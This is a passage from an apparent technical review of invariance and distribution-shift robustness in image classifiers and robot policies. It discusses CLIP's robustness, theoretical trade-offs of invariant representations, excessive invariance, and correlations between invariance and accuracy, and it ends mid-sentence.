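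These side effects suggest that robustness to one factor may not extend to the others. Colour jitter did little harm, though, since the error ratio for pose stayed close to 0.8. The ratio can also rise without any new errors on pose. If overall error falls from 20% to 19% while error on pose stays at 16%, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

A ratio below 1 means that pose was one of the easier factors, which seems to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues. The results probably differ because most poses in ImageNet's validation images resemble those in its training images, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues tested networks on poses missing from training. Annotators marked a difference in pose for about 80% of the validation images, and a sample of 12,000 training images had a similar mix of factors. Both results fit the view that networks can handle the kinds of variation they were trained on.

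Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 existing networks. Those trained on more data were more accurate across the factors, but methods designed to improve robustness, such as CutMix and AutoAugment, brought no significant improvement. The networks' errors were concentrated in the same factors as errors in ImageNet's labels, so some apparent weaknesses may come from the labels.

### The source of CLIP's robustness

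CLIP loses much less accuracy than earlier networks on several shifted test sets, including ObjectNet. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of five differences that might explain this: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to give matching pairs similar representations.

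More accurate networks usually do better on shifted images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Let β(a) be the accuracy on shifted images that is typical of ImageNet-trained networks with ImageNet accuracy a. The effective robustness of a network f is its advantage over that baseline:

ρ(f) = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

In earlier work, Taori et al. and Miller et al. found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out dataset size as the explanation for differences in effective robustness.

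To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained networks on the same photographs with either captions or class labels. The two kinds were about equally robust on most of the shifted tests, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. The choice of written prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness either.

They then trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images, a more varied collection, without using the captions. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name, which served as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with captions. Training on the images without their captions therefore produced almost all of the CLIP model's robustness.

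Contrastive methods such as SimCLR train a network to give similar representations to differently altered copies of one image, which is a form of invariance training. In their results, these methods produced little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. This supports the claim that special objectives add little, at least when they cover only alterations that a program can make to a flat picture.

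Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images, but they compared whole image collections, which also differ in other ways. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences from ordinary networks explained its robustness.

CLIP may have done well on the tests because its training data already contained very similar images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training image did. This removed 12 million of 201 million images.

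CLIP models retrained without near copies of the test images scored 44.1% on sketches, down from 50.2%, and 67.9% on artistic renditions, down from 72.9%. On ObjectNet, accuracy hardly changed, at 44.4% compared with 44.0%. These copies therefore explain little of CLIP's robustness, and apparently none of its robustness to ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints.

Some of the same researchers later found a gap in this argument (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). Deleting a sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of cats, and at least 6.4% of the reduced collection consisted of drawings, paintings and other renditions. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural photographs and used it to build training sets of 57 million images with a known mix of the two. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

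| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing under a quarter of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on most rendition tests was about 40% of what it reached when trained on the same number of random web images. This ratio stayed stable as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Adding photographs helped a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

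These results strengthen the case for varied data but limit what one can expect from it. CLIP became robust to renditions largely by training on renditions. On shifted test sets of natural photographs, including ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as CLIP models trained on the full mix. This may be because web photographs show more viewpoints than ImageNet does, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted images only by style, so their results don't test this explanation. The same test for pose would require removing every photograph of an unusual pose from the training data.

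### Whether scale covers rare poses

A large enough collection might include rare poses by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues compared two versions of four network types, one trained on 1.2 million images and the other on a 14-million-image version of ImageNet. After fine-tuning on objects in standard poses, the average pose gap was 50 points for the networks trained on the smaller collection and 48 for those trained on the larger.

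They also tested two CLIP models without further training. One, trained on 400 million images, scored 30.1% on standard views and 16.0% on new poses. The other, trained on two billion, scored 31.9% and 15.9%. Five times as much data did not improve the score on new poses, but both models scored so low on standard views that the rendered images or the class names must have caused some of the errors.

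Other tests of CLIP from this period also found that its accuracy depended strongly on viewpoint. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) rendered objects from 144 directions. CLIP's average accuracy was 23.8%, while its accuracy from the best direction for each class was 40 points higher. Picking the best direction after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but almost certainly doesn't account for all of it.

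More recently, Uselis and colleagues separated the amount of data from its variety by independently changing the number of images, the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations. They found that variety, and not amount alone, determined how well networks handled new combinations. The pretrained models they tested, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance but far from perfectly.

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different task, predicting the viewing direction from a frozen network's features. Expanding the training set from 33 scenes to 132 by adding versions with a different appearance improved accuracy on familiar camera paths, but hardly helped on elliptical paths, which were absent from training. The extra scenes varied the objects' appearance, but the test required more varied camera paths.

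Newer foundation models still depend on viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measured how well such models mark out objects in an image. Performance typically fell as the camera moved further from the reference views, even for DINOv3, which was among the best. In *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), a study of reasoning across several views, accuracy rose as the number of training examples grew from 1,000 to 300,000. But accuracy fell sharply when most of the important visual evidence was hidden, no matter how much data the models had.

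None of these three studies measures object classification, so they are indirect evidence about how today's largest models classify rare poses. Gemini's near-human score in the test by Ollikka and colleagues could be due to scale, varied training data or something else.

### Variety as a way to produce invariance

A defender of invariance can reply that varied data works by making classifiers invariant. If a classifier correctly labels every car from both the front and the side, its predictions are by definition invariant to that change in view. On this account, both approaches work through invariance, but one adds images while the other adds a term to the training loss. Some methods do both. For example, *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP on images of objects from several viewpoints, explicitly to make it invariant to viewpoint.

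This reply works for invariant predictions but not for invariant representations. Uselis and colleagues found that when networks see more combinations, their representations become sums of separate parts. For a car seen from the front, this would mean

r(car, front) = u(car) + v(front),

where u depends only on the class and v only on the pose. The last layer can then ignore v, even though r still contains the pose. Uselis and colleagues also prove that a network with this structure can generalise perfectly after seeing only a few of the possible combinations, so separating pose from class can be enough without removing it.

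Large pretrained models retain information about pose, so training on varied web data has evidently not taught them to discard it. *PoseBench* (2026) found that pose information is widespread in the features of vision foundation models, and that the amount does not rise steadily with model size. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) recovered information about an object's rotation from the internal features of vision-language models, but less of it when the angles differed only slightly. These findings don't prove that the retained pose information is harmless, since many such models still fail on unusual views.

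Invariance learned from examples may also be narrower than its defenders want, because it may not extend to classes without varied training images. The networks that Ibrahim and colleagues trained with varied images of 27 classes did not learn to ignore the colour of the light for the other 27. Those classes would have needed varied images of their own.

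## The case that invariance can harm

Sceptics of invariance have four main arguments. A transformation may change the correct label, an independence penalty may destroy information about the label, removing a feature may make learning harder, and a network may fail to detect changes in the object itself. Most of these are objections to the wrong kind or amount of invariance rather than to invariance itself. But invariance itself can lower accuracy when an object's own features are too unreliable to identify it. On the coloured digits, ignoring colour lowered accuracy by 15 points as long as the original correlation between colour and label held.

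### Transformations that change the label

A classifier that gives the same answer for every orientation can't tell a 6 from a 9, so if the two digits are equally common, it labels at most half of them correctly.

A nuisance by definition leaves the correct label unchanged, so this doesn't count against invariance to nuisances. It matters in practice because developers usually choose one set of transformations for a whole dataset, while the safe set differs between classes and even between images. A 0 remains a 0 at any rotation, but a 6 that already leans far to the left can't turn much further before people read it as a 9. The problem extends beyond digits. Wang and colleagues' 2026 test of vision-language models included pictures whose meaning changes when they are inverted.

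Singhal, Esteves and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance*, let a network choose the range of transformations for each image. They use a normalising flow, a network that turns simple random numbers into samples from a more complicated distribution. For an image x, it produces a distribution g(T | x) over transformations T, such as rotations and shifts. A classifier f then labels several transformed copies, and the final prediction is their average:

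p(y | x) = E[ f(y | T(x)) ], where T follows g(T | x).

This resembles averaging over a symmetry group, except that the range depends on the image. Training the flow minimises

(average classification loss) − α H(g),

where H is entropy, which grows as the range widens, and α sets how much a wide range is worth. Without the entropy term, the range shrinks to a single transformation as the model overfits the training images. With it, the range widens until the extra errors outweigh the extra entropy. For a 6, errors rise steeply once the rotated copies start to look like 9s.

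On a set of 0s, 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s, the flow learned almost the full circle of rotations for 0, 1 and 5, and rotations of up to about 90° in either direction for 6 and 9. Augerino, an earlier method that fits one range to the whole dataset, learned a much narrower range for every digit.

The range can also compensate for a change of pose. If a 6 tilts by 30° and its predicted range shifts by 30° the other way, the classifier sees the same set of copies as before. Singhal and colleagues prove that the predicted probability of a class changes by at most

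2 (M − m) × TV.

M and m are the highest and lowest probabilities that f assigns to the class over the two ranges, and TV measures the mismatch between the ranges after allowing for the tilt. The prediction stays the same if either M − m or TV is zero.

They compared their method with Augerino and LILA, which also learns one shared range. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. In the unbalanced version, the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest.

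| Method | CIFAR-10 | Unbalanced CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 74.1% | 70.8% | 99.1% |
| Augerino | 79.0% | 63.6% | 98.3% |
| LILA | 84.2% | 76.4% | 99.4% |
| Singhal and colleagues | 86.8% | 78.1% | 99.2% |

Augerino scored 7 points below the baseline on the unbalanced photographs, so a learned range can hurt performance. Choosing a range for each image doesn't always help much. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 64.5% with ordinary random cropping and to 65.4% with learned cropping. These are standard tests with no deliberate shift in conditions, so they provide little evidence about generalisation to new ones.

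The method is weakest on poses unlike those in training, because the flow can't reliably estimate how far such images are from their usual orientation. Singhal and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the image by the average of its predicted range, predicting a new range and repeating until the average was close to zero. With this procedure, a flow trained only on rotated copies of two cartoon pictures could align handwritten 0s, 1s, 3s, 8s and 9s. It failed on 4s and 6s, partly because the procedure could settle at several orientations.

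The original paper also reported that this procedure made a CIFAR-10 classifier more robust to unusual rotations. Singhal and colleagues removed that result after finding a bug in their code, and they acknowledge that the alignment doesn't work reliably on CIFAR-10. All their experiments use two-dimensional transformations, such as rotating or cropping a picture, so they don't show whether a similar method could handle changes in 3D pose, such as a bus turning round.

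### Independence that conflicts with the label

The 60% limit on accuracy in the car-and-bus data is an instance of a theorem that Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved for groups of people. Suppose a share p₁ of front views and a share p₂ of side views show cars, and a classifier labels the same share of each as cars. In each pose, the error rate is at least the gap between the true and predicted shares, and the two gaps add up to at least the distance from p₁ to p₂:

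error on front views + error on side views ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If a class makes up 90% of images in one condition and 10% in another, a classifier that must predict that class equally often in both will have error rates that sum to at least 80%, or 40% on average. This holds for any network and any amount of data. Each percentage point by which the predicted shares may differ lowers the minimum sum by one point, so allowing a 30-point difference lowers it to 50%.

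The bound applies to the data on which the independence holds, and accuracy can be very different on another mix of poses. Suppose each image contains enough information to identify the vehicle. The most accurate classifier that satisfies the condition labels all images of the rare combinations (cars from the side and buses from the front) correctly, but only about 56% of images of the common ones. Its accuracy is 60% on the training mix, 78% on balanced data and 96% on the flipped data. The pose rule scores 90%, 50% and 10% on the same three datasets. So even this badly chosen penalty could improve accuracy under a large shift, although a classifier that identified every vehicle by its shape would score 100% on all three.

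This classifier recognises every car from the side but misses many from the front, so its predictions are not invariant to pose. Forcing them to be statistically independent of pose caused this difference. The bound is therefore an argument against the unconditional requirement r(x) ⟂ z on unbalanced data, but not against giving the same answer when only the pose changes, which the perfect classifier does.

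Developers can also accept partial independence. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) studies which combinations of accuracy and invariance can be achieved, and describes how to reach intermediate ones by choosing at random between existing solutions. Choosing by coin toss between the perfect classifier and the one with 60% accuracy gives 80% accuracy on the training mix and a 40-point difference in the predicted shares of cars, which is exactly what the bound allows.

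NuRD's weighting makes p₁ equal to p₂, which lowers the bound to zero and removes the conflict. Applying the penalty within each class also avoids it.

### Matching training images to new ones

The same problem arises in domain adaptation, where domain-adversarial training tries to give labelled training images and unlabelled images from the new conditions the same distribution of representations. If 90% of the training images but only 10% of the new images show cars, a classifier that uses perfectly matched representations must predict the same share of cars in both sets. If it makes no errors on the training images, it labels 90% of the new images as cars and is wrong on at least 80% of the new images.

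Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a bound that also covers imperfect matching:

training error + new error ≥ ½ (d_label − d_rep)².

Here d_label is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two collections' class proportions, and d_rep is the same distance between their representations. Both range from 0 to 1, and the bound applies when d_label is at least as large as d_rep. The more closely the representations match, the higher the minimum error.

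For class shares of 90% and 10%, d_label is about 0.73. With perfect matching, the bound then implies an average error of at least 13%, while the simpler argument implies at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight.

They also show that matching can fail when the class proportions are equal. In their example, each image is a single number. The training images are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are cars. The new images are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are cars. In both sets, the rest are buses. (The car and bus labels are added here for illustration.) The rule "car if the number is between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every image in both sets correctly.

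Adding 1 to each training image and subtracting 1 from each new one spreads both collections evenly between 0 and 1, so the representation is perfectly invariant. But the training cars are now in the upper half, and the new cars are in the lower half with the training buses. Any rule gets each point right in one collection and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

This example violates r(x) ⟂ z | y, because cars have different representations in the two collections. A developer with labels for both collections could detect the mistake, but in domain adaptation the new images have no labels. This is a more serious objection than the bound, because a developer could see good training accuracy and perfect matching and still miss the failure.

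In an experiment with three collections of digit images, Zhao and colleagues found that domain-adversarial training raised accuracy on the new collection during the first few iterations, then gradually lowered it while training accuracy kept rising. The collections had different proportions of each digit, so the decline is consistent with the theory, but overfitting to the training collection could cause a similar decline.

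In other cases, developers would do better not to match at all. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples where ordinary training on the labelled collection alone outperforms matching, and argues that invariance is too strict a requirement when the two collections partly overlap.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, correct for the class proportions before matching. They give each training image of class y the weight

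w_y = (share of y in the new collection) / (share of y in training).

The class shares in the new collection are unknown, but the classifier's predictions can help estimate them. Suppose half of the training images show cars and half show buses, and the classifier labels 80% of each class correctly. In the new collection, it labels 68% of the images as cars. If s is the true share of cars, then 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.68, so s = 0.8. Dividing each class's new share by its training share gives cars a weight of 1.6 and buses a weight of 0.4.

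This estimate assumes that the classifier is as accurate on each class in one collection as in the other. That follows if the representation satisfies r(x) ⟂ z | y. Training is meant to produce this same condition, so a poor representation can lead to misleading weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, the sum of the two collections' error rates is at most twice the highest error rate for any class in training. They report that adding the weights improved three existing methods, with the largest gains when the class proportions differed greatly.

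Correct weights don't rule out the example with numbers between 0 and 1, because the class proportions there are already equal. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that weighted matching is enough if the classes form separate clusters and each cluster contains the same class in both collections. A developer can't be sure that these conditions hold without labels for some of the new images.

### Removing a feature that the label does not need

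Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a feature can raise the error when training examples are scarce, even if the remaining features fully determine the label.

In their simplest example, the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features. A spurious feature, s = z₁ + az₂, adds no information because z₁ and z₂ determine it completely. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

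Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does for linear models when it starts from zero. Without s, the weights on z₁ and z₂ are 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which reduces the sum to 2. Its prediction is then

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + az₂.

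z₂ never varied in training, but s gives the model an implicit weight of a on z₂. For a new object with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the correct output is 4. The model without s predicts 2, while the model with s predicts 4 if a = 2 and 0 if a = −2. In general, removing s raises the error whenever a is between 0 and 4.

With a third core feature, removing s can affect groups differently. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and set z₃ = 0 in the training example. The model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, while the model without it predicts 2z₁. Removing s hurts groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in z₃. If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated and have mean zero, removing s raises the overall squared error when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

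Balancing the data doesn't solve this problem. Khani and Liang prove that even if the spurious feature s is independent of the label in both the training and test data, removing it can raise or lower the error, depending on how the core features vary.

They also trained small networks on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether each person was wearing lipstick. One network received a separate input recording whether the person was wearing earrings. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

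| People in the photographs | Share of test images | With earring input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Removing the input lowered overall accuracy by one point, but raised it by 26 points for people wearing only earrings and lowered it by 11 for people wearing both earrings and lipstick. The overall loss depends on how common each group is in this dataset. If the four groups were equally common, so that earrings and lipstick no longer went together, removal would raise accuracy from about 73% to 78%.

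Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a network that also used earrings, its accuracy under the worst choice of earring input fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

More training data should reduce these problems, because the spurious feature matters most for core features that the training examples leave undetermined. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

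Khani and Liang also recover most of the lost accuracy with self-training. The model that uses s first labels a large set of unlabelled images. A second model, which doesn't receive s, then learns from these labels and the original ones. In the linear example with a = 2, an unlabelled object with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 has s = 2, so the first model gives it the label 2. The second model can learn from this to give z₂ a weight of 2. On the celebrity photographs, self-training with 50,000 unlabelled images raised the accuracy of the model without the earring input from 82.5% to 83.2%, while its accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 59%.

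The self-trained model doesn't use s either, so invariance to s can't explain the earlier loss. The model trained without s on the original labels alone lacked information that would have helped it learn, and self-training supplied that information indirectly.

### Insensitivity to the object itself

A classifier that relies on pose alone is invariant to shape, so it gives the same answer for a front view of a car and a front view of a bus. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such failures excessive invariance. In their most striking cases, a picture changes so much that a person would label it differently, but the network's output stays the same.

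To find out what a classifier ignores, researchers built a network whose steps are reversible, so it keeps all the information about an image until the final decision. They then held the information that determines the decision fixed and varied the rest. The resulting pictures looked like objects from other classes, yet the network gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes exactly the same probability as it had for the original image. Its error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, similar to that of some standard networks of the time. The researchers found the same weakness in ResNet-152, a widely used network without reversible steps.

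Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss. Let r be the part of the representation that determines the decision and n the rest. The total information about the label y in an image x is

I(y; x) = I(y; r) + I(y; n | r).

Ordinary training increases only the first term. Once r is enough to label the training images, the network gains nothing by using the further evidence in n. But it might need that evidence to identify the object in new conditions, for example when a bus's grille is hidden but its row of windows is visible.

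To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the label from n, while training the network to make that classifier fail. This moves evidence about the label from n into r. Domain-adversarial training also trains a network against a classifier, but to remove nuisance information from the representation, so the two methods correct opposite errors and can be used together. The findings support removing only what is irrelevant to the label. They don't show how often natural changes in pose or lighting cause such failures, because the researchers constructed the pictures deliberately.

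Developers can also cause excessive invariance by training a network to withstand small changes to an image. They often define "small" by a limit on how much each pixel may change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that such limits don't match what people see. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways changes many pixels but not the label, while changing just 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. With a low limit, the network may still react to harmless changes that exceed it, while a high limit trains it to ignore changes that alter the label. No single limit avoids both errors, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches the labels is as hard as the classification task itself.

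They tested this by altering handwritten digits and asking 40 people to label the results. One network had a mathematical proof that it would keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 digits that one author altered by hand, the network agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the change.

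When people saw an automatically altered image as a different digit from the original, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time at the same limit, while five networks designed for robustness agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Training against larger pixel changes made networks disagree with people more.

Standard tests can miss this because their digits are unusually clean and uniform. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in this dataset, though it probably wouldn't in handwriting generally. An overly invariant network can rely on such a correlation and still score well.

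Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in photographs, but used digits because networks at the time could not withstand large pixel changes in more complex images. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the networks agree with people more often, so invariance to real nuisances partly offset the excessive invariance. Networks trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

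## Does invariance itself raise accuracy under shift?

Networks whose predictions change little when someone rotates a photograph or removes its colour also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar images. Invariance may cause the higher accuracy, but accuracy may also cause invariance, since a network that labels both versions of a picture correctly gives them the same label. A larger training set could also improve both. Experiments that change invariance can separate these explanations, and the best controlled ones so far use robots rather than image classifiers.

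### A correlation across 150 networks

In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) compared 150 ImageNet classifiers. 100 of them were trained only on ImageNet, 35 were first trained on a much larger collection, and 15 also learned from large sets of unlabelled images. The researchers tested the classifiers on eight datasets: ImageNet's validation set, three newly collected versions of that set, a blurred copy of it, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

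Their measure, effective invariance (EI), compares a network's prediction for an image with its prediction for a transformed copy. If p and p′ are its confidence in its top class for each version, then

EI = √(p × p′) if the top classes agree, and 0 if they differ.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "bus" with 90% confidence and a rotated copy "bus" with 40% confidence. Its effective invariance (EI) is the square root of the product of the two confidences, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If the network labels the copy "car" instead, its EI is 0. Deng and colleagues averaged this score over all test images. They measured rotation invariance by rotating the images 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and colour invariance by converting them to greyscale.

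The correlation between rotation EI and accuracy was above 0.91 in their main comparison, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For greyscale, it was 0.90 on the validation photographs, 0.87 on one of the newly collected versions and 0.94 on the renditions. On the two hardest test sets, where more than half of the networks scored below 20%, both kinds of EI still had correlations of at least 0.88 with accuracy. (Deng and colleagues first converted each accuracy a to log(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%.)

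Since EI doesn't require labels, a developer could use it to choose a network for a new collection of unlabelled photographs, whether or not invariance itself raises accuracy.

### What effective invariance measures

If a network's output is the same for both versions of an image, then p = p′ and EI equals p. A network that is 40% confident both times scores 0.4 and one that is 95% confident scores 0.95, although neither changed its prediction. Deng and colleagues intended this, because they think an unsure prediction should not count as highly invariant. But more accurate networks may also be more confident, which would produce some of the correlation without a difference in invariance.

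The correlation depends heavily on how invariance is measured. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Because a smaller divergence means more invariance, a strong link would give a correlation near −1. It was −0.86 on the validation photographs, but −0.30, −0.17 and +0.13 on three shifted test sets. EI's correlations on the same four sets were between 0.91 and 0.93. Deng and colleagues explain that networks often spread their probabilities over many classes on hard images, so the two outputs look alike even when the top class changes. This is a reasonable objection to the divergence, but it also means that the strong correlation under shift depends on using a measure that rewards confidence.

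Confidence doesn't fully explain EI's correlation with accuracy. Deng and colleagues found that average confidence alone did not correlate strongly with accuracy on the shifted test sets. On those sets, agreement between the top classes, without confidence, also correlated less strongly with accuracy than EI did.

However, accuracy itself produces some agreement. If a network correctly classifies a fraction a of the original images and a fraction b of the rotated ones, its two answers must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the images. With 90% and 85% accuracy, they agree at least 75% of the time. If the network is right on only 20% of the originals, its answers can't agree much more than 20% of the time unless it often makes the same mistake on both versions of an image. Some correlation between agreement and accuracy would therefore appear even if invariance had no effect on accuracy.

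Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They measured the EI and accuracy of individual trained networks on many test sets of corrupted photographs. Across the test sets, the correlation between EI and accuracy was above 0.93 for each of the three networks in the main experiment. Each network's weights stayed the same, so the differences in its EI came entirely from the images. EI must therefore partly measure how easy the images are to recognise.

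Extra training data is a likely common cause of higher EI and higher accuracy, since networks that had it tended to score higher on both. On the two hardest test sets, most of the networks trained only on ImageNet clustered at low accuracy, so the linear relationship depended largely on the networks with more data.

Deng and colleagues also compared 14 ResNet-50 networks trained with strong data augmentation with three trained on additional real images. The augmented networks followed the general trend on the validation photographs and the renditions, but not on the photographs chosen to make ResNet-50 fail. The three trained on additional images followed it on all of these sets. Three networks are too few to establish that real data works better, and Deng and colleagues call this an initial observation.

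Rotating a flat picture is also a poor substitute for changing an object's pose, because it reveals no hidden surfaces. Cooper and Harari (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found that training on a larger number of fully seen objects helped networks recognise other objects in new orientations, but only when those orientations were flat rotations of familiar ones. None of the eight test sets was built around rotated pictures either. If rotation EI predicts accuracy on upright sketches, it probably reflects a network's general quality rather than a specific ability that the sketches require.

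The greyscale results fit a causal explanation somewhat better. The correlation was highest for renditions, where ignoring colour should help most because they often have unusual colours. But it was only 0.04 higher than for the validation photographs.

Averaging any network's outputs over all four orientations makes it perfectly invariant to the three rotations, but this can raise the error when most test pictures are upright. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not follow the trend they report. Such networks would test causation better, because their designers set the invariance directly.

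### Three changes to training

In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations* (2022), Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues changed how they trained networks, then measured both accuracy and invariance. They used four image datasets: handwritten digits in nine positions, toy vehicles and computer-rendered cars in different orientations, and household goods photographed by a robotic arm under controlled lighting. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines published a version of the paper as Memo 119.

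As in Madan and colleagues' experiments, the networks had to classify images showing combinations of class and condition that were missing from training. The share of combinations included in training rose while the number of training images stayed fixed, so any improvement came from variety. When the share was low, a standard network's accuracy was between 40 and almost 80 percentage points lower on the missing combinations than on those included in training.

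Sakai and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They continued training long after accuracy on familiar combinations had stopped improving. Accuracy on the missing combinations often kept rising slowly.
- They adjusted the momentum of batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activity inside a network using averages over many images. Momentum controls how quickly the stored averages change.
- They added an invariance term to the training loss. For pairs of images from the same class, it penalised the distance between the activity that each image produced in a late layer.

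Each remedy improved accuracy on the missing combinations, in some cases by more than 20 points. Each also tended to make individual neurons in the intermediate layers more invariant to orientation or lighting. Madan and colleagues had already linked this kind of invariance to success on unseen combinations. When a remedy increased it, accuracy improved in most trials.

This is better evidence than a comparison of 150 unrelated networks, because the training images were the same with and without each remedy. But only the invariance term targets invariance directly. Longer training changes many things at once, and could improve both invariance and accuracy by producing better features. In standard software, batch-normalisation momentum affects only the stored averages that a network uses at test time, not the weights it learns. Steadier averages could make neurons respond more consistently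 and also prevent errors for reasons unrelated to invariance.

The invariance term doesn't isolate invariance to pose either. The two images in a pair need only belong to the same class, so two different cars facing the same way also count as a pair. Minimising the distance between them makes the network ignore differences between car models, and the tighter grouping of each class might be what improves accuracy. Ruling this out would require a version of the term that compares different cars in the same pose.

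### Robots and new camera angles

A robot's control program, called a policy, turns camera images into movements. The correct arm movement doesn't depend on where the camera is, as long as the camera can see what matters. In a simulator, researchers can render the same moment from two cameras to get pairs of images that differ only in viewpoint.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, trained policies to place an object on a plate while other objects cluttered the table. The policies learned by trial and error, with rewards for success. Peng and colleagues added two terms to the training loss:

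α × D(original, same task) − β × min(c, D(original, changed task)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's movement probabilities in the two scenes. The first term trains the policy to act the same way when only irrelevant details change. The second guards against excessive invariance by training it to act differently, up to a limit c, when the target object moves.

For the viewpoint test, the policies trained with the camera rotated by up to 20 degrees. Within that range, success rates were about the same with the added terms (70.4%) as without them (71.0%). Beyond it, the terms raised the success rate from 27.9% to 38.3% at 24 degrees and from 20.6% to 32.9% at 28 degrees. Even with the terms, though, the policy did far worse there than within the training range.

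Peng and colleagues tested the two terms separately on new table textures, lighting, object positions and amounts of clutter, but not on new camera angles. Average success across these changes was 46.3% with neither term, 58.9% with the invariance term alone, 48.0% with the sensitivity term alone and 62.9% with both. Under new lighting, the invariance term alone raised success from 28.5% to 44.6%, although none of the pairs it used differed in lighting. But ordinary training did not use the extra images in the pairs, so some of the gain could come from seeing more varied images.

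Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, removed this ambiguity by training two policies on the same 583,648 pairs, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps. The only difference was the weight λ on a term that penalised disagreement between the two camera views. They set λ to 0 for the control and 2 for the other policy.

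Let D₀ and D₁ be the predictions from the two cameras, u the correct movement, m the average of the predictions and d half the difference between them. The loss is then

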